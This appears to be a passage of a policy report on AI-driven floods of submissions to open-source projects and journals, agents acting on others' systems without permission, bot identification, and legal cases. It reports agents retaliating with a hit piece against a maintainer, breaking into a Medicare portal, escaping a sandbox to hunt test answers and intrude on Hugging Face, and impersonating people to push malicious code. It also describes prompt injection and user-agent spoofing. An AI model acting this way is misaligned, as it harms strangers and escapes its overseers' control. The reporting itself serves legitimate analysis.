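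GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) describes a cap on how many pull requests these users can have open at once. An agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, but drafts do not, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. If the cap is three and a contributor's agent has written ten changes, the contributor has to choose which three to submit first. This shifts some of the sorting to the contributor, who benefits from a merge. Newcomers can still send in a first change, which they could not do if the project were closed to outsiders.

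A per-person cap on pull requests does little when a hundred people each send one poor change, or when one person sends a poor change to each of a hundred projects. GitHub is exploring controls that work across projects. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes maintainers, including one from the software installer Homebrew, who say the caps have made reviewing manageable again. GitHub chose those quotes and gives no figures from before and after the change.

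According to the same post, developers merged over 90 million pull requests a month in 2026, up from about 25 million in January 2023. These figures cover accepted changes across the whole site, including those that colleagues send each other at work, so they are a poor measure of how much unwanted code volunteers receive.

### More papers for the same reviewers

arXiv is a website where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is a genuine piece of research, but do not review it in depth. arXiv received about 17,000 papers a month in 2023. In September 2025 it received a record 26,000, mostly because of new submitters, according to Data & Society, a research institute.

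Submissions to journals and conferences have grown too. Dahl, who manages the ScholarOne platform, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) that submissions to journals on the platform grew by 17% in the first quarter of 2025 and 33% in the first quarter of 2026, or about 56% over two years. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 21,575 papers for its main programme in 2025, up from 15,671 the year before. Machine learning has also attracted more researchers and money, so AI writing tools cannot account for all of that increase.

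Some reported surges in papers are partly due to how the papers were counted. Woit, in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, counted 1,192 papers in one branch of theoretical physics on arXiv in December 2025, against 780 a year earlier, and raised the possibility that AI agents were producing them. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, noticed that the search dated each paper by its latest version. If an author posts a paper in June and revises it in December, the search counts it in December until another revision moves it again, so recent months look unusually busy. Fowlie simulated a field with a steady 250 new papers a month and got an apparent surge in the latest month.

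Evidence from moderators' workload is harder to dismiss. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the site's rejection rate has risen and that the number of papers it holds for closer checks has risen even faster. At engrXiv, a smaller site for engineering papers, moderators declined roughly half of submissions, according to its *Wrap of 2025* (2025).

### Fake references and AI detectors

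Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist, which anyone can check by looking up the citation. A study described by The Next Web found at least one fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* reports a much higher rate, with the journal rejecting 9% of submissions over such references. That figure covers all submissions, including papers that no one will publish, and the journal only started tracking the problem in summer 2025.

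People misquoted references before chatbots existed, but a tenfold rise in about two years is hard to blame on ordinary carelessness. Fake references reveal only careless use of AI, since someone can generate an entire paper and then check its citations. A paper with one fake citation may also contain real research.

Pangram, whose AI-detection software Shah and Levy used on court complaints, scanned papers and reviews for ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference. It classified about 21% of 75,800 reviews and 1% of 19,490 papers as fully AI-generated.

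The detector's errors matter much more for the count of flagged papers than for the count of flagged reviews. In Shah and Levy's study, Pangram's detector wrongly flagged one of 800 complaints from before 2023. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 95 ICLR reviews, under 1% of the roughly 15,900 it flagged, and about 24 papers, or one in eight of those it flagged. But one false alarm in 800 is too few to measure the rate precisely, and the true rate could be as high as 0.7%. At 0.7%, false alarms could make up about 3% of the flagged reviews and two-thirds of the flagged papers. The rate for scientific writing may also differ, because complaints are a different kind of text.

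The finding that AI wrote many ICLR reviews is therefore fairly reliable, but the 1% figure for papers is not. Even a perfect detector could not show whether a reviewer had read the paper and then asked AI to write up their notes or had never opened it. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) describes a journal whose submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's launch. That rise is a simple count, and the figures for rejections and fake references do not depend on a detector either. The claim that many of the submissions were "detectably" AI-generated presumably does, so it calls for similar caution.

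### When AI writes both the paper and the review

Peer review is useful partly because reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose a paper has a fatal flaw and each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of missing it. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. If all three give the paper to the same model and copy its answer, the chance could stay at 50%. The editor would receive three reports that agree and might trust them too much.

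The risk may be greater if the author used the same model as the reviewers. An author can ask the model for objections and revise the paper until it finds none, while leaving in a flaw that it cannot detect. The paper would then be likely to pass an AI review, and the editor might wrongly assume that several experts had examined the experiment. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, from Schneier on Security, describes reviewers using AI on papers that AI may have written as one of several arms races, but gives no data on how often this happens.

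Some reviewers use AI even where a conference forbids it. The machine learning conference ICML divided its 2026 reviewers between a policy that banned AI and one that allowed limited help. It hid instructions in the papers' files telling any AI model to include random phrases in the review. It then rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the ban. A person would almost never write these phrases by chance, so this method produces far fewer false accusations than judging a reviewer's style. But it misses reviewers who notice the instructions or delete the phrases.

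### New rules for authors

arXiv has mostly made authors prove more before they submit. Its computer science section now accepts review articles and position papers only after peer review elsewhere, because AI can produce them especially easily, according to The Decoder. Since January 2026, a university email address alone no longer qualifies a new author to post.

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear evidence that they did not check AI-generated text. Research Information lists examples such as invented references and a chatbot's note to "fill it in with the real numbers". A section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal. After the ban, arXiv may require authors to get their work through peer review before posting it. Sigurðsson says the requirement typically ends after three such papers. Co-authors who agreed to be listed normally share the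 penalty.

The evidence this rule requires should make wrongful bans rare, but authors can avoid a ban by tidying up a worthless paper. Enforcing the rule also takes a lot of work. Zhao and colleagues found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint sites in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. They expect thousands of arXiv papers a year to contain some.

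In October, arXiv reportedly went further and limited each submitter to two papers a month. Large research teams can get around the limit by having different members submit, according to the astronomy blog telescoper (2026), which relayed the announcement.

### Help with writing and reviewing

AI also helps honest authors. Many researchers did not grow up speaking English, but according to Physics Today, about 99% of arXiv submissions are in English. Well-funded scientists could always pay an editor to polish their English, according to the essay on Schneier's site, and now almost anyone can get similar help. Some of the increase in submissions may therefore be sound research that its authors would otherwise have struggled to write up. If reviewers used to treat clumsy English as a sign of poor work, losing that signal makes their judgements fairer.

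AI may help reviewers too. In a randomised trial at ICLR in 2025, an AI system read reviews and privately suggested improvements, such as making a vague criticism more specific. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions updated their reviews. The trial shows that AI can improve a review while leaving the judgement to a person. It doesn't show that AI saves time, since revising a review takes extra work. A more obvious way to save time is to have software check that references exist before any reviewer sees the paper.

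Detectors could take away some of these benefits. If a researcher writes her findings in Indonesian and has AI translate them, a detector may flag the text even though every result is hers. Under arXiv's ban, she can use the translation as long as she checks it.

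## When agents act on other people's systems without permission

Most of the people who flooded journals and open-source projects were following the rules, and the harm came mainly from the volume of what they sent. But an agent can also do harm with a single action that nobody permitted. More clerks would help a parking office handle a flood of honest appeals, but they wouldn't stop an agent from getting into the case system and marking a fine as paid, which the office may not notice.

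The same rate can therefore matter much more for one kind of harm than for the other. One extra appeal in every thousand barely lengthens a queue, but one break-in for every thousand visits would be intolerable. Permission also differs from preference, since a shop may want to keep out an agent that breaks no law.

### Why agents overstep

One cause is that the agent pursues a goal further than its user intended. For example, when the driver's agent can't upload the photograph, it instead alters the city's records, which the driver had neither mentioned nor ruled out.

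An agent can also act on someone else's system because a boundary was badly configured. A contractor might test an agent on a copy of the parking portal without realizing that the copy is still connected to the real one.

An agent can also follow instructions that a stranger has planted in something it reads, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a driver's agent might read a page about parking rules that contains hidden text telling agents to send the driver's documents to another address. The model receives both the driver's request and the page as text and may treat both as instructions, which would make the driver a victim too.

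Finally, the user may intend the harm and tell the agent to break in. An outsider who sees only the result often can't tell which of these causes produced it.

### An attack on a volunteer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make it faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name.

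In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says he had set the task aside for beginners and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to make the change. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica then attributed AI-invented quotations to him in its coverage, and later admitted it.

The agent harmed Shambaugh's reputation by publishing a post on its own site, without breaking into anything. He could not find out who ran it until the operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. The Decoder reports that the operator called the project a social experiment, apologised, and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared. The operator had an obvious reason to say so, and an anonymous account is hard to check.

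Shambaugh had thought that either a person told the agent to retaliate or the behaviour grew out of a file that described the agent's personality and that the agent could edit. He thinks the difference hardly matters, because either way people can now harass strangers easily and without being traced. That may be true for the victim, but a court would want to know what the operator intended.

The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. He left it running for six days after the post, according to a later article by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

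### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. The company was evaluating an unreleased model without the usual safeguards. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way in.

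The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes these events, drawing on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had called the agent's contact with the Institute and two state bodies "entirely normal". Trying to get non-public data is hardly normal use, even if the attempt fails and does no damage.

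The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it and at least 29 more to report it, and the government then took nine days to pass the report on to the office. OpenAI had emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

The government's own systems had missed the intrusion. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it might never have been discovered without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during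 training. The monitoring had allowed it to report another incident, in New South Wales, within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws, again with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they got out, searched other companies' systems for answers to the test, and ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also took passwords and other credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The incident also affected a customer of the cloud company Modal.

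Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Its reconstruction lists 17,613 actions, according to a count by the blogger Dubach. The company went to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July. Its staff had seen earlier warnings. In late May, one team noticed agents reaching the internet, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

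The agents had a strong reason to look elsewhere for answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages they were not supposed to be exchanging. OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded some similar shortcuts during training. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but kept going because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not help them.

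The agents described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in some of their written reasoning, so ignorance of the boundary does not fully explain what happened. When one agent held back, another posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents can adopt goals from one another, much the same weakness that prompt injection exploits.

Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the research model mainly responsible and delayed some training. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents.

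### Fake identities in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem later that month, although it had given its agents internet access on purpose. It was running a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

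In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and posed as several invented people to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. They found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

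The figure of 10 in 122 hides a large difference between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Even the 21% figure is not a reliable rate for Mythos 5. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left online, so the runs were not independent.

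AISI had also set up some of the tasks incorrectly, which led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. This can't fully explain their behavior, because agents also overstepped in some runs where the instructions were correct. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI assumed well-trained models would not need to be told.

### Rates in ordinary use

Three of the four incidents happened in tests that developers or a government institute ran, with safeguards reduced or missing. The fourth involved the matplotlib agent, which belonged to a member of the public. AISI reports "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios", but says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

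No rate appears to have been published for how often agents do this in ordinary use. The nearest figures come from the companies' searches of their own records. OpenAI reviewed "billions" of training and evaluation runs and had notified more than 100 organisations by October, or roughly one organisation for every ten million runs, or fewer. But many of those runs may have been unable to reach an outside system, the review was unfinished, and customers' sessions are a different activity. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites, but that result does not cover other targets. Its earlier finding that 0.8% of business customers' tool calls appeared irreversible does not measure unauthorised actions either, because customers usually want the irreversible actions.

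Unauthorised actions could happen regularly even if very few tasks led to them. If five million people each gave an agent ten tasks a week, and one task in a million led to an unauthorised action, there would be 50 such actions a week. Ordinary users' agents have more safeguards than the agents in these tests, but fewer specialists monitor them. The Medicare case suggests that some owners of the affected systems would not notice the unauthorised actions.

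### Who may be liable

Nobody can sue or prosecute an agent, so any liability has to fall on a person or company behind it. That could be the user who set the goal, the deployer that configured the agent and gave it tools, or the developer that trained the model. One party can fill several of these roles.

| Case | User and deployer | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | An anonymous individual | Several companies |
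| Medicare portal and Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| British test | AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI, which let AISI switch off their filters |

Users are most clearly responsible when they wanted the harm. Someone who tells an agent to break into the parking system is responsible in much the same way as if they had used any other software. A driver who asked only for an appeal is in a different position, because crimes of unauthorised access usually require the person to have known or intended that the access was unauthorised.

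A civil claim for carelessness does not require that kind of intent, but the victim has to show what a careful deployer or developer would have done. OpenAI's admission that staff missed early warnings would probably help Hugging Face in such a claim. AISI's case is harder, since it says that open internet access had been common practice in such tests. A contract is unlikely to settle the matter. Unlike Doctronic's patients, who accept its terms of service, Shambaugh had no agreement with anyone behind the agent that attacked him.

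Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. None of the four cases appears to have produced a court ruling.

Australia's federal police said they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article states that the agent broke no current law, but the absence of a complaint does not establish that. Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which draws on Associated Press, describes whether it did as unresolved. The prime minister, Anthony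 Albanese, did not answer the question directly when reporters asked.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach, though the government has not published the review. One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop it (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). Prosecutors might not have to prove that anyone at the company knew about the break-in, but they would have to establish what counts as reasonable steps in a field where practice changes within months. The offence as described is aimed at developers, so it would not by itself cover somebody like the matplotlib agent's operator.

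Albanese also said that AI companies would have to report such incidents, which they now do at their own discretion. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the recommendation is only for the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

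A reporting duty would have helped Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, because OpenAI knew about the breach for weeks before telling the agency. It would do less for someone in Shambaugh's position, because no company could see everything the agent in his case was doing, and its operator has still not given a name.

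## Telling agents from people, and deciding which to admit

A website could respond better to both floods and break-ins if it knew which visitors were agents and who ran them. Hugging Face, for example, shut out intruders a week before OpenAI identified them as its own agents.

### Why the usual checks fail

The city could use robots.txt to ask bots not to access its appeals form. A compliant crawler reads the file first and follows it, but the server will still send the form to any program that ignores the file. Some companies don't apply robots.txt to requests prompted by a user. Search Engine Journal (2026), a trade publication, warns that programs fetching pages for users of OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Amazon may bypass it. On the publication's own site, the program OpenAI uses to fetch pages for users made about 11,100 requests a day, compared with 790 from the company's training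 crawler.

Each request also carries a user-agent string, a line of text that names the visitor's software. The digital rights group EFF asks bot operators to use it to say who they are, what the bot is for and how to reach them. But the visitor writes this text and can claim to be anything, including an ordinary copy of Chrome. A site can check some claims by comparing the visitor's internet address with a list that the operator publishes. This works for a crawler that runs on a company's own servers, but not for Claude Code on a programmer's laptop.

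A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the traffic lights in a set of photographs. AI models can now solve many of these puzzles, and an agent that gets stuck can ask its user to help. Honest visitors still have to solve them, which is hardest for people with poor sight. EFF warns that CAPTCHAs and fingerprinting, which recognises a browser by its technical details, reduce privacy and make sites harder to use.

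Agentic browsers are especially hard to classify. One that runs on the driver's laptop uses her internet address and her login, so it looks like the driver to the city. Meta's Muse runs on a cloud computer, so its requests come from a data centre, like those of many crawlers. Blocking data centres would therefore stop Muse but miss the agent on the laptop.

### What the Bamberg study measured

In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) sent automated browsers to the home pages of 10,000 of the most popular websites and counted how many refused them. They used Chromium and Firefox, each with and without a visible window. Osmonbekov reported that these University of Bamberg researchers had found detection systems "misfiring on real traffic" at rates of 7–15%, but they didn't measure that.

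| Automated browser | Sites that loaded | Sites that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, no window | 55.5% | 15.2% |
| Chromium, with window | 64.4% | 7.2% |
| Firefox, no window | 64.6% | 6.8% |
| Firefox, with window | 64.6% | 6.8% |

Most of the remaining sites failed for technical reasons, such as an address that didn't work. Among sites that either loaded or refused, about 22% refused Chromium without a window, and 9–10% refused each of the others.

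These are percentages of websites, not of visits. Every visitor was a program, so most refusals were correct detections. The researchers attribute the refusals to bot detection at 82% of the sites that refused at least one browser, and say the rest may have had other reasons, such as blocking visitors from certain countries. The browsers also ran undisguised in a German data centre, so the results are a poor guide to how sites treat agents on home computers. To measure false blocks, researchers would have to count how often sites turn away people.

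The study shows how easily a visitor can get past some checks. When run without a window, Chromium normally identifies itself as "HeadlessChrome". The researchers changed this to "Chrome" and revisited the sites that had refused only the windowless version. Of the 784 that responded, 590 (75%) now let it in.

In a separate study, Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues (2026) do report an error rate for people. Their detector uses only a server's ordinary logs, specifically user-agent strings and requests for the icon that a browser shows in its tab. In a test on more than 4.6 million requests, it caught 67.7% of bot traffic with a false-positive rate of 3%.

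The harm from wrongly flagging 3% of people's requests depends on the mix of people and bots visiting a site. If a site gets 5,000 requests from people and 5,000 from bots, the detector flags 150 of the people's requests and 3,385 of the bots', so 4% of the flagged requests are mistakes. With 9,000 requests from people and 1,000 from bots, it flags 270 and 677, and the share of mistakes rises to 29%. Van Boxem and colleagues suggest using the detector as a first filter and giving a further test only to visitors it can't classify. That would be much fairer than refusing everyone it flags.

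### How an agent can sign its requests

A more promising approach is for agents to identify themselves in a way that others can't forge. An agent credential is a verifiable statement of which agent is making a request and who operates it. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare has proposed, provides one using a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key produces signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them but can't produce new ones. For the parking appeal, it would work as follows:

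1. The agent's operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests the appeals page, the operator's software adds a signature that covers the name of the city's site, the current time and an expiry time. The request also tells the city where to find the public key.
3. The city's server fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if the signature has expired or if anyone has altered the details it covers.
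4. The city applies its own policy. It might let any signed agent read the rules, for example, but accept appeals only from agents whose operators it knows.

The signature names the city's site, so someone who copies it can't use it on another site. The expiry time limits how long they can reuse it on the city's site, and the operator can prevent reuse there by adding a single-use number.

A valid signature shows that the sender had access to the operator's private key. Unless someone has stolen the key, the city knows which operator to contact or block. The signature does not show that the operator is honest, since a fraudster can set up a new website and publish a key there within minutes. It also does not show that a driver asked for the appeal or that anyone is supervising the agent.

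A valid signature doesn't stop an agent from breaking into a site. If the agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal had signed its requests, staff would have known whom to call, but only after they noticed the intrusion. An agent can also hide its origin by leaving its requests unsigned. Unsigned visitors might be people, old crawlers or agents, so a city that still serves people can't refuse them all.

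Signing is harder for agents that run on users' own computers. If every copy of a browser contained the operator's private key, somebody could extract it and use it in other software. The operator would instead have to sign each request on its own server or give each copy a separate key. Most of the verifiable crawlers on Search Engine Journal's list still rely on published internet addresses, though the search company Exa offers signed requests.

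### Payment schemes and proof of personhood

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on Web Bot Auth, according to Observer. A shop has to know who runs the agent and whether the cardholder agreed to the purchase. Payment networks are well placed to help, because they already connect shops with cardholders' banks and have rules for disputed charges. They could also exclude an operator whose agents caused too many disputes. But these schemes offer little to the parking office, since filing an appeal usually involves no payment.

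Proof of personhood addresses a different problem, which is one person pretending to be many. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before, then gives them one credential. World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, does this by scanning irises. The holder can prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The site sees a code that stays the same on each visit but differs from the codes other sites see. This would have helped curl, whose banned reporters could open new accounts the next day.

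| What the visitor presents | What the site can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | What the visitor claims to be | Whether the claim is true |
| Address on a published list | Which company's servers sent the request | Who asked for it, and why |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Which operator's key signed the request | Whether a person asked for it or is supervising |
| Payment credential | Which agent is paying, and for which cardholder | Whether the agent understood what the cardholder wanted |
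| Proof of personhood | That the credential belongs to a person, and whether it has been used there before | Whether that person or an agent is clicking |

The main objection to proof of personhood is that it could end anonymous use of the web. If many sites required it, people would have to submit a passport or an iris scan to do ordinary things online. Supporters reply that cryptography can separate enrolment from use, so the issuer can't see which sites someone visits and the sites can't combine their records about that person.

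That addresses the fear of tracking well, provided the site doesn't also ask for a name. But the issuer may still hold sensitive data that somebody could steal, and people who lack documents or refuse a scan would still be shut out. A student who gives an agent their college password could also give it this credential. Proof of personhood can therefore help limit how many accounts someone has, but it can't show who took a quiz. A parking office has little use for it, since each fine already has a reference number.

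### Amazon v. Perplexity

A site that can identify an agent may still not have the right to keep it out. The leading American case concerns Comet, an agentic browser from Perplexity. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction* (2026), when a user asks Comet's Assistant to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

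Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

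Amazon argued that Perplexity had covertly entered customers' private accounts, created security risks and ignored requests to stop. Perplexity replied that users may choose any AI to help them. It also said Amazon's real complaint was that agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both companies have money at stake, since Amazon sells advertising and Perplexity wants people to shop through its browser.

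On 9 March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction barring the Assistant from Amazon's store while the case continued. The court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, and that permission from Amazon's customers did not change this (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal, according to Retail Insight Network. EFF and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, backed Perplexity in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

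The appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim because Comet's users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers. The court wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges.

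Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). That left the ruling in place and returned the case to the district court, which has not yet fully decided it.

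The ruling is narrower than either company's slogan, because it covers only "access" under the two hacking laws. The court left other legal claims open and said Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. So Amazon may forbid customers to use agents, but enforcing the ban would mean acting against people who are trying to buy something. Amazon may also try to block the Assistant, but would first have to recognise it.

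Where an agent's browser runs may matter in later cases. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the same appeals court had held a company liable for using people's Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though those people had given permission. The judges treated the Amazon case differently partly because users reached Amazon through their own computers. An agent like Muse, whose browser runs in the cloud, might therefore get a different result.

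Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, points to an older case that Ticketmaster won in 2007 against RMG. RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets and, as he understands the facts, also helped disguise their requests. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's provider does for its users, and to hold some providers responsible. He sees good arguments on both sides, since sites must be able to keep out attackers but will claim more control than they need.

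### Institutions that refuse agents

The University of Victoria announced restrictions on AI agents on 13 October 2026. The notice on UVic's *IT support & services* page describes agents that sign in to websites and perform tasks for a user, although Head Topics linked the restrictions to crawlers that scrape libraries. The university has good reason for caution, because an agent with a student's password might be able to read the student's email and drop their courses. But if the agent runs on the student's laptop, the university may have trouble telling it from the student, so the restrictions probably depend heavily on students following them.

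Several Canadian banks took similar steps that month. TD and RBC said they were blocking personal agents from online banking, and BMO said it did not permit agents on its digital services. TD indicated that its block would last until it had suitable safeguards and ways to authorise agents. According to Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada’s biggest banks as fears grow*, a transaction can't count as unauthorised if the customer shared their login with the agent. A customer whose agent sends money to the wrong account may therefore struggle to get it back.

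Wikipedia requires bots that edit at scale to get approval in advance. In March 2026 its volunteers blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist, which had disclosed on its user page that it used AI but did not have approval (IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026)). The volunteers had accepted some of its changes before one of its articles struck them as machine-written. The approval rule let them block the agent without proving that its articles were bad, but they still had to notice it first.

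A parking office has less freedom to refuse agents than a shop or an encyclopedia does. Someone who can't use an agent on Amazon can shop there themselves or go elsewhere, but only the city can cancel a driver's fine. Some drivers may also need an agent because they can't see the form or use a mouse.

The office could instead set different requirements for each kind of action. Anyone could read its rules, but filing an appeal would require the fine's reference number and the driver's confirmation. A code sent to the driver's phone would show that somebody with access to the phone had approved the appeal. A code sent by email would be weaker evidence, because the driver's agent may be able to read the inbox. Either way, the office would have a named person responsible for the appeal and wouldn't need to know who typed it.

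### Cloudflare as gatekeeper

Many small institutions leave these decisions to companies such as Cloudflare. Gundelach and colleagues found that Cloudflare accounted for 14.5% of the internet addresses behind the 1,000 most popular sites, but 37.6% of those behind the top million. They suggest that smaller sites choose it for its free and cheap plans, which include bot detection by default. Of the 2,128 popular sites they tested on Cloudflare's network, 37% refused at least one of their test browsers.

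Cloudflare has also blocked AI crawlers by default since July 2025, according to Observer. If Web Bot Auth spreads, sites will need to know which operators' signatures to trust, and many will probably use whatever list their provider supplies. One company could then decide, in practice, which agents can reach a large part of the web. Cloudflare also serves AI companies, and has helped OpenAI keep ChatGPT's search results current by telling it when pages change.

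Site owners can change Cloudflare's settings or switch to a competitor, and any site can check a Web Bot Auth signature without Cloudflare's help. Large companies will probably use these options. A small library with no programmer is more likely to keep the default settings, and may never learn which visitors they block. Those visitors can include researchers. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 studies that used automated browsers to examine the web, and 83% did not discuss whether sites had blocked their browsers.

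The risk would be smaller if Cloudflare published its criteria for trusting an operator and let rejected operators appeal, and if independent organisations kept their own lists. Otherwise, a volunteer could build an agent for blind users that signs every request correctly and is still blocked from thousands of sites whose owners never decided to exclude it.

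## Limits, fees and automated processing

Even if a parking office knew who had sent each appeal, it would still have to decide them all. It could try to reduce the number of appeals by limiting them or charging for them, or try to decide more of them by redesigning its form or using its own AI. The table compares these responses, building on a comparison by Schmitz and colleagues.

| Response | How soon it works | Whom it deters | What better agents change |
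|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits and closed channels | Almost at once, even during a surge | Bulk filers, or everyone who relied on the closed channel | Agents can get round limits that aren't tied to a verified identity |
| Fees and deposits | Quickly where a payment system exists | People with weak or small claims, and people without cash | Little, because an agent can't make a fee cheaper |
| Redesigned forms, and services without an application | After months or years | Mainly people whose case doesn't fit the form | Forms get easier for agents to fill in, but a service without an application gives them nothing to submit |
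| AI that helps process submissions | Quickly for one step, slowly for a whole service | Nobody directly, though it can misjudge valid cases | Agents can write whatever the AI favours |

### What governments have tried

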